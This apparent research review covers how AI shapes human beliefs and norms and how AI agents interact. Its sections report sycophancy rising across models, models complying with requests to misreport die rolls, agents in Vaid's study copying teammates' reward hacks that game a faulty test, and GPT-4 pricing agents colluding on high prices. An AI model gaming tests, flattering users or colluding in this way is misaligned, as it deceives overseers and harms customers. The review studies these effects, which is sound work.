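Both the AI's more biased answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to have contributed. The same kind of learning can also help people. In another task, participants estimated what share of a field of dots was moving right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased one skewed their estimates. The two algorithms influenced participants equally, although participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

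Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

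Nobody knows how long these effects last. The researchers also didn't train a second model on the people the first had influenced, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would keep growing, level off or fade.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them in an authoritative tone, and then learn the beliefs this has strengthened. After many rounds, most of a population could hold the same false belief and be hard to persuade otherwise.

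Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same number, such as the effect of a diet on weight. In each round, every user makes a new measurement with some random error. The AI combines all the users' beliefs and announces the result, and each user combines that with their own measurements. By Bayes' theorem, a user should give more weight to the more precise source:

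new belief = (p × m + λ₂ × q × b) / (p + λ₂ × q)

Here m is the average of the user's own measurements and p is their precision, which rises as the measurements accumulate. The AI's belief is b, its claimed precision is q, and λ₂ is how far the user trusts it. When λ₂ is 1, the user takes the AI's claimed precision at face value, and when it is 0, the user ignores the AI. λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each user, defined in the same way.

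The trouble is that users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence when it already includes their own opinions. The AI makes the same mistake about them. If every user has one unit of confidence, the AI adds these up to (N − 1)λ₁, and each user gets back (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will fail to converge on the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

and will converge on it otherwise. Above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially merely by going round the loop, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate. Errors in the earliest measurements therefore never average out. With 100 users, the threshold is at λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1. If both were 0.2, each unit of confidence would come back as four.

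The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. A belief counts as false unless it is exactly right, so the group could be confident and still close to the truth. A large group crosses the threshold easily only because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it gave all the users together no more weight than one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

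They also simulated the process with language models in place of people. In each round, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano consulted an "authority", another copy that had read all their opinions, and then updated their views. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the result shows how lock-in could happen but is only weak evidence of how likely it is.

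The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a set of conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. The researchers sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree, with broad subjects dividing into narrower ones. They counted messages as diverse if two ideas picked at random usually belonged to distant branches. The main analysis covered ideas about morality, politics and religion.

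The website switched to a new version of a model three times during periods with enough data, and the trend in diversity turned downwards after each switch. Other measures of diversity gave mostly the same result for two of the switches but mixed results for the third. Over the whole year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the drop didn't come just from a change in who used the site. All six estimates pointed towards less diversity after a new version, but only two were statistically significant.

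Qiu and colleagues describe this as "partially supporting the hypothesis" and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Other events around the same time could have changed what people asked about, or people may have moved certain tasks from one model to another. The new versions could also have caused the drops without learning users' beliefs, for example by being better at a few popular tasks and so narrowing what people used them for. The study assumes that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general, because OpenAI may not have trained its models on these conversations.

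### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The withdrawal of GPT-4o shows how users can influence a company's next models. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after 451 days as the default. Many users protested, and the company brought it back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it (Small, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, 2026), and some users built their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026).

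Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Users wrote about the value they had built up through long use, and many doubted that the new models were adequate replacements. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) covers 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% expressed attachment to it. Some users also objected on principle to losing the choice.

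*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how successive GPT models handle users' psychological safety, mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Their protests can then affect the models that replace it. OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

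This is one of the more complete examples of the loop in a real product, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o made users want warmth. People who already wanted a warm chatbot may have been the most likely to stay with it, and posts with a campaign's hashtag come from its most committed supporters. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, so most people had apparently moved on, though some may have had no choice because the company had restored the model only for subscribers.

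### Correcting, switching and leaving

One objection to all of these arguments is that people aren't passive. They can complain, ignore bad advice, check facts elsewhere or move to another product. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic update four days into its release, partly because of users' feedback. Some people deliberately correct a system, like the music listeners who rated songs to steer their recommendations. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without learning from people both work against lock-in. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people's initial bias about the faces disappeared with practice but returned when they started working with the AI.

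But people can correct only what they notice. The flattery in April 2025 was easy to notice, but participants in the dots experiment underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. Switching to another model can also be hard. Wu points out that it may not be a real alternative for someone whose habits and ways of working depend on the old one.

Companies can also measure sycophancy and train against it. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), an online check of companies' claims, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than its earlier Opus 4.1. The broader trend looks worse. Vladimir Gubailovsky's news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models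 change over time. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had become worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

The two findings are compatible, because one company can reduce sycophancy on a particular test while sycophancy increases across models in general. The contrast with invented references fits the argument about approval, because a user who discovers a false reference has a reason to click thumbs-down, while a user who enjoys being told they were right does not.

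When dissatisfied users leave, the problem can become harder for a company to see. Suppose that 60 of 100 users like a flattering model and 40 dislike it. If half of those 40 leave, 60 of the remaining 80 like it, and approval rises from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their mind. To tell this apart from a real change in taste, the company would have to compare the same people's ratings over time and find out why the others left.

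## How AI use shifts what people and AI agents treat as acceptable

A chatbot that praises a man for skipping a friend's wedding may change how he sees his own behaviour. His next decision also depends on what he thinks other people do and whether he expects his friends to blame him. If enough people's expectations change, the norm changes too. AI may be changing norms about honesty, writing and cheating in this way, but people also change their behaviour because something has become easier or because they copy what they see.

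### What others do and what others approve of

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes norms as rules that people prefer to follow under certain conditions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* explains that these conditions are empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what other people do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. A person's own view of right and wrong may differ from both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect others to follow a rule follow it themselves.

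In a university course that bans AI-written essays, a student might believe that half the class uses AI anyway and that most of the class considers it cheating. AI could change either belief in several ways.

AI can write an essay in a minute that would take a student a weekend, so more students cheat and their classmates come to expect it. Cheating may also look less serious once respected students do it.

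AI use can hide whether a student or a machine wrote an essay. Students who can't tell have to guess how common AI-written essays are, and they may guess far too high or too low. A student can also feel less responsible for sentences that a machine wrote.

It spreads examples. Students pass round prompts and finished essays, which show both how to do it and that others have done it.

Finally, AI use can leave violations unpunished. Norms are typically "kept in place by social sanctions", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*. If lecturers give an essay a good mark because they can't prove it is AI-written, the class may conclude that the university doesn't really mind.

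### How one student can change the outcome

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how individual decisions of this kind add up. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must do something before that person does it too. At that number, the benefits to that person start to exceed the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to the essays.

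Suppose the students' thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The student with threshold 0 uses AI whatever anyone else does. That is enough for the student with threshold 1, the two of them are enough for the student with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 use it. If r(t) is the number who have used AI by round t, and F(r) is the number of students whose threshold is r or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

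and the process stops when F(r) = r.

If the student with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first student would still use AI, but nobody else would be willing to be second, so AI use would spread no further. A lecturer might describe the original class as dishonest and the changed class as honest with one exception, although 99 of the 100 students are the same in both. Granovetter warns that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does, or to assume that a group that acts together shares a norm.

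In the stalled class, the cascade would start again if a better AI tool lowered everyone's threshold by only one.

| Thresholds | Students using AI, round by round |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 1, 2, 3, 4 … 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … |
| The same class after every threshold falls by one | 1, 3, 5, 7 … 100 |

Nobody in the third row has changed their mind about whether using AI is right. A false rumour could have the same effect. If the students in the stalled class believed two people had used AI when only one had, both students with threshold 2 would use it too, and the rest would follow.

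Real groups are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that Granovetter's original article didn't test the model on data, and that it assumes people act at exactly their threshold. They let people act a little unpredictably, with the probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where T is a person's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and a smaller m means more randomness. With m at 0.2, each student with threshold 2 has a 45% chance of using AI when only one other student has. The gap therefore rarely stops the cascade, and the average student's attitude becomes a better guide to what the class will do. Randomness can also start a cascade in a group where nobody has a threshold of 0.

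Trivedi and colleagues cite threshold models to argue that the timing, scale and interface of an AI system may determine which of several stable outcomes a society reaches. The models show that this is possible, but applying them would require knowing people's actual thresholds.

### Tipping points in a naming game

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested a related idea with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, the players met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used the same alternative name.

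In five groups, these committed players made up less than 25% of the total, and by the end an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name. In the other five groups, they made up 25% to 31%, and 72% to 100% of the other players switched to the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed player made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues stress that they don't expect 25% to be a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point is higher if people remember more of their past encounters, and slightly higher if they are attached to the old convention. The players also had no reason to prefer one name to another except that it matched what others chose. Once they expected others to use a different name, that name paid best, and they could switch to it without accepting anything they had thought wrong.

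The experiment didn't involve AI either. The researchers suggested that governments might use paid commentators as a committed minority on social media. Automated accounts could presumably do this more cheaply, but people may discount accounts they suspect are automated. Online communities, unlike the experiment, also don't pay members each time they agree.

### Delegating dishonesty

Using a machine can make people feel less guilty about cheating, even when nobody else is watching. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), using a task in which people roll a die in private and report the result. For each of ten rolls, participants earned the number they reported in US cents. Earlier research had found that cheating on this task predicts real dishonesty, such as dodging fares on public transport.

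The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Some of those using the machine wrote a rule for what it should report for each number. Others chose one of three sets of examples to train it on, in which the reports were honest, sometimes inflated, or always 6. The rest set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
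|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for a machine | 75% |
| By choosing training examples | 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | 15% |

A second study let people choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" can't avoid knowing that this is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. Because participants were randomly assigned, the interface very likely caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show that anyone's norms changed, since the groups differed in how they gave instructions, not in what they knew about other people's behaviour. Some participants may also have assumed that researchers who offered a profit setting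 didn't object to its use, which would be a change in what those participants thought was allowed.

People don't seem to have sought out the interfaces that made cheating more comfortable. The researchers had expected more delegation when people could use examples or a dial, but about half delegated with each interface. In a later study, after trying the different arrangements, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

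That later study compared AI models with human assistants. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines for more of it than they asked people. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, while most human assistants refused, even though complying would have earned them more.

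The researchers repeated the comparison with a task in which participants had to declare their earnings and pay 35% of them to the Red Cross as a tax. The models complied with about 60% of the requests for full cheating, while people complied with 25% to 40% across the two tasks. Reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong reduced their compliance. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the die to the end of each user's instructions worked best, but this is hard to do for every task someone might delegate. All four models are now old, so current ones may comply less or more.

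When a human assistant refuses to help a boss cheat, the boss learns that someone disapproves. If people delegate more work to machines that comply, they will meet fewer such refusals and could eventually become less sure that others object to cheating. The experiments were too short to test this. Han and colleagues list the long-run effect of delegation on honesty norms among the open questions for their field.

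### AI's words in human speech

Language gives a better view of slow change, because people leave dated records of how they talk. Early versions of ChatGPT strongly favoured words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for these words in 737,083 hours of podcasts for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a study they have since enlarged. They kept only unscripted conversations, because a script might contain words that came straight from a chatbot.

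Words go in and out of fashion, so a rise in "delve" after ChatGPT's release wouldn't prove much alone. The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often people would have used the word without ChatGPT. They combined other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids into a blend whose popularity had followed that of "delve" before November 2022, then used the blend's later popularity as the forecast. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than forecast (95% confidence interval: 22% to 63%).

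Two checks support the result. When the researchers applied the method to the comparison words, only about 1% of the results were as extreme. They also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in various earlier months, and found no rise after those dates in the words it uses unusually often. The effect was weaker in a general sample of podcasts, where use of these words rose by 9%, and in sports podcasts their use fell slightly.

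An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to cause such a change. Participants played a guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. Participants seem to have imitated the chatbot without forming a new belief about which word is proper, although the experiment measured their word choice only minutes after the game.

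The later decline of "delve" looks more like the effect of a norm. Its use peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell, ending 15% below the forecast in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then the word was well known as a sign of AI writing, and speakers may have avoided it for fear of what listeners would think. But OpenAI's newer models had also stopped favouring "delve" and removed it from texts they edited, so speakers may have been copying the models again. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed popular.

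### When AI changes the argument

AI can also change what a text argues without changing what its author believes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 could use a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily were 69% more likely to take no side than those without a chatbot. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

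The researchers randomly decided who could use the chatbot, but not who would rely on it heavily, and people with weak opinions may have been the most willing to let it write for them. A second test avoids this problem. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 students had written essays about self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three AI models. The students had made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that all moved the essays in the same direction. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked only to correct the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

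They also compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, each with one review that a detector classed as human-written and one that it classed as AI-written. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The paper's abstract puts the difference at a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3. The AI reviews were more than twice as likely to comment on reproducibility and less likely to discuss the clarity of the writing. Differences between papers can't explain these results, because the comparison is between reviews of the same paper, but reviewers who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't.

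All of these results could occur without a change in anyone's standards, because the software supplied the words. A norm could form if authors notice what reviewers now reward and start to believe that a good paper should contain it. Human reviewers, who are also authors, might then apply the same standards without using AI.

### Conventions in groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks over several steps, often with tools such as a code editor. As companies use more agents together, the agents also respond to one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a version of the naming game in pairs. Each agent chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if both partners chose the same letter and losing 50 if they didn't. It could see the results of its last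 five games, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group. With each of the four models tested, all the agents in a group ended up using the same letter.

The groups favoured certain letters even when single agents didn't. When Llama 3.1 agents had to choose between Q and M, they split almost evenly in their first game, picking M 50.8% of the time, but their reactions to failure were less balanced. After failing to match with M and then Q, an agent chose M next in 85% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it returned to Q in only 45%. Small differences like this accumulated over many games, so a developer who tested agents one at a time would have missed the group's bias.

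The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. This is another reason not to treat the 25% in the human experiment as a constant. But the agents, like the human players, earned points for matching, so their choices show coordination rather than moral approval. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

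### How cheating spreads among AI agents

In a more recent study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program and check it with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so a correct program would always fail that test. The instructions banned writing code just to get past a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, its program detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

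Some agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments. These results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
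|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted and then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The 94% comes from teams in which the cheats arose naturally, perhaps on the problems where cheating was easiest. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained, and adding one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The effect is still large, but the 44% baseline is much higher than the earlier one.

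Vaid compares the accepted label to a group norm, because it showed agents what the system tolerated. The label matters, since agents copied the same cheat less often after an audit had reversed its acceptance. But the label came from an automatic check, so agents could also learn from it what would pass. Among agents working alone with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that programs which pass the visible tests are accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this. Most of the effect didn't depend on having a teammate to follow, since agents copied an accepted cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record attributed it to their own earlier attempt, and in all 84 when the record attributed it to a teammate.

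Imitation also explains some of the cheating. An agent can learn from a cheat in the record how to pass a test that honest programs fail, which may be why a third of agents used the method even after a reviewer had rejected it. Warnings from honest teammates helped much less once a cheat had been accepted. With a warning in the team chat, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one.

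Vaid also tested whether the cheating lasts. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on the next problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The cheating seems to have depended on what the agents could see at the time.

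Whether agents copied the cheat also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied it, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but mentions a different study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so other kinds of rule-breaking may spread differently.

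### Separating norms from costs and imitation

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when conditions change. The table applies them to a class where most students have started using AI for their essays.

| What changes | If low cost was the reason | If imitation was the reason | If a norm was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI becomes slow and expensive | Use falls quickly | Use falls less while examples remain | Use falls less while students expect others to continue |
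| Students stop seeing examples | Little change | Use fades | Little change until expectations shift |
| Students learn that most classmates disapprove | Little change | Little change | Use falls |

Real cases will mix the three. A student who hears that classmates disapprove may also worry that one of them will report it, and so see a greater risk of punishment. Researchers would have to measure that perceived risk separately.

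A good study would follow the same students for several years, at universities that introduced an AI tool at different times. Each term, it would record how much they used AI, how many classmates they thought used it, how many they thought disapproved of it, and whether they disapproved themselves. If the tool's low price came first and beliefs changed only after use had spread, price would better explain why use began to rise, even if a norm later sustained it. If beliefs about approval changed first, and use then rose most among the students whose beliefs had changed, that would suggest a norm was responsible. Students who joined later would be especially useful to study, because they could show whether the new norm had outlasted the conditions that created it. It would have done so if they learned from older students that AI-written essays were acceptable, and criticised classmates who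 objected.

The same approach would work for the other findings. Researchers could have people delegate die rolls to a machine for several months, then ask them to report some rolls themselves. If honesty in those reports dropped well below 95%, delegation would have made people less honest in their own reports, not just more comfortable cheating through a dial. For "delve", researchers could follow individual speakers and record which chatbot each one used. Speakers who dropped the word after hearing that it sounded like AI, while their own chatbot still used it often, would be avoiding it for social reasons.

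A study that would take years with people could take days with AI agents. Researchers could replace the members of a team one at a time, clear the old cheats from the shared record, and see whether the remaining agents still taught newcomers to cheat. Vaid's test with written notes was a small version of this, and very little of the cheating passed to the next agent.

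## When sensible individual responses leave everyone worse off

A student who thinks the rest of the class uses AI for essays may get a lower mark by refusing to use it, even if everyone would learn more without it. Companies can face a similar coordination failure when deciding how long to test a new model. But cooperation that helps companies doesn't always help everyone else. For example, sellers who learn to cooperate on prices do so at their customers' expense.

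### Testing longer or releasing early

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, have each built a new model and must decide whether to test it for longer or release it early. The table shows their profits in this invented example, with A's first and B's second.

| | B tests longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **A releases early** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both release early, neither gains a lead and both must deal with faults. If only one releases early, it earns T and its rival loses the market.

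When T is 4, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A earns more by releasing early whether B tests (4 instead of 3) or releases early (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both release early and end up with 1. Promising to test won't help, because each company would gain by breaking the promise. A fine of more than 1 for early release would help, because testing would then give each company a higher payoff whatever its rival did.

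When T is 2, perhaps because customers avoid a faulty model if they can get a reliable one, there are two equilibria. A company does best by testing if its rival tests, and by releasing early if its rival does. If p is the chance that B will test, A should test when

3p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means that p is more than one half. No fine is necessary here. Credible evidence that the other company is testing, such as an outside inspector's report, could be enough.

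Repetition can rescue even the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each company tests for as long as the other does, and releases early for ever after the other's first early release. Breaking the pattern earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If a company values each round at δ times the one before, it should keep testing when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

or when δ is at least one third.

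Real payoffs are much harder to establish. Han and colleagues expect the incentives of companies, governments and users to lead to races in some conditions and cooperation on safety in others. They warn that small changes in incentives may have large and lasting effects.

### How pricing algorithms learn to charge more

The threat of retaliation can also keep prices high. Two sellers each have a reason to undercut the other, but both earn less if both do it. Keeping prices high protects the sellers' earnings, but buyers pay more. Competition law therefore tries to prevent the kind of cooperation that might be welcome between companies testing AI models.

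Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms can learn to price this way without instructions to collude or any means of communicating. They used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action pays best in each situation. Each seller could choose from 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged in the previous period. That gave 225 situations and a table of 3,375 entries. Each entry, Q, estimated the long-run profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation. After every period, the algorithm updated the entry it had just used:

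new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new situation)

Here α is the speed of learning, set at 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the weight on future profit, set at 0.95. If an entry was 6, the seller earned 0.35, and the best entry in the new situation was 6.2, the entry rose only to about 6.04. The algorithms chose prices at random at first and gradually relied more on their tables.

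The last term in the formula makes retaliation possible. A price cut may bring a good profit today but lead the rival to charge less too, and the algorithm can learn to account for the resulting loss of future profit.

In 1,000 sessions for each setting, the sellers ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned over ordinary competition. The figure was 85% in the main experiment, 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It was only 16% when δ was 0.35, as one would expect if the prospect of later losses was keeping prices up.

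Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to undercut for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute that conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and again found high prices. But in 960 pairs, a seller also cut its price after its rival had raised one, which suggests that the cuts were not a punishment for undercutting. In 914 pairs, the sellers returned to their usual pattern from every possible combination of prices, not just after a price cut. The sellers had also apparently not discovered their most profitable strategies, since the researchers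 calculated that switching to the best possible strategy against its partner's fixed one would have raised a seller's profits by 17.5% on average.

Calvano and colleagues found much smaller missed gains than Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did, and in about half of their sessions no change of strategy would have been profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't contest those figures, but they used a different training schedule and measure. High prices look robust across both studies, but the reason for them remains in doubt.

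When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithmic sellers from different training runs and stopped them from learning further, the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80%. Forcing companies to change their pricing software might therefore disrupt coordination, but only until the new algorithms adapted to each other.

### Petrol stations and language models

Q-learning is too slow for most shops. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take over a year and a half at one price change a minute. More advanced algorithms can sometimes settle much faster, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026).

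The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. According to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the team measured how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met that test.

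Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, for example from 8 to 9.2 cents a litre. Stations without local competitors gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Margins in those markets were almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted it.

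Better demand forecasting doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should also help a station that has no rivals. Adopters also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but not a price rise. The estimates depend on identifying the adopters correctly and on brands having made no other changes at the same time that affected margins. Germany requires stations to publish their prices, which helps drivers find cheap petrol but also lets the software track every rival's prices.

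Language models don't need a long training period in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano and colleagues' for 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales for up to 100 past periods, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of its competitor being a machine.

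The researchers ran 21 sessions with each of two sets of instructions. In one set, they repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, they noted that a lower price usually increases sales volume. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. A later version of the study found similar results with GPT-5.2.

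To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound sessions and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more, so what its notes said about price wars did affect its prices. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) used a game where sellers choose quantities and found that language-model sellers can also cooperate by dividing up products instead of raising each price. These are simulated markets with few competitors, but they show that an ordinary instruction to make money can be enough to produce this behavior.

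### What the law can reach

Competition law mostly targets agreements. Clark and Ershov write that it already covers companies that agree to collude through software, but that in most countries a company doesn't break it by adopting pricing software independently.

American cases have focused on software that competitors share. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords, and more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused it of helping them coordinate. The US Department of Justice sued in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar RealPage from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and would let it train models on such data only once the data is 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a monitor.

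California went further with Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026. The law covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, whether public or private. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and prohibits coercing anyone into adopting its prices. It also makes cases easier to bring without direct evidence of an agreement. New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them.

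Software makers can adapt by replacing private data with public or older data, as the settlement allows. RealPage has also challenged local bans in court as restrictions on free speech. Rules against pooling private data should stop landlords from learning their rivals' secrets, but such rules probably would not have covered the sellers in the experiments. Each seller ran its own algorithm, without any agreement, and needed only the others' published prices.

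Clark and Ershov discuss testing algorithms in simulated markets and flagging any that punish price cuts. The later findings make this harder, because an algorithm can cut its price after a rival does without having learned a punishment strategy, and its behaviour can change completely with a new partner. A ban on certain rules in the code would miss Fish and colleagues' agents, whose prices depended on a sentence or two of plain English.

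### When everyone has their own agent

Sellers' algorithms cooperated in ways that hurt their customers, but AI agents acting for people who share something often cooperate too little. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used five models and 77 scenarios to compare a coordinator, which is a single agent serving a whole group, with a team in which each person had their own agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, with team members able to message each other.

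| What people shared | What the score measures | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
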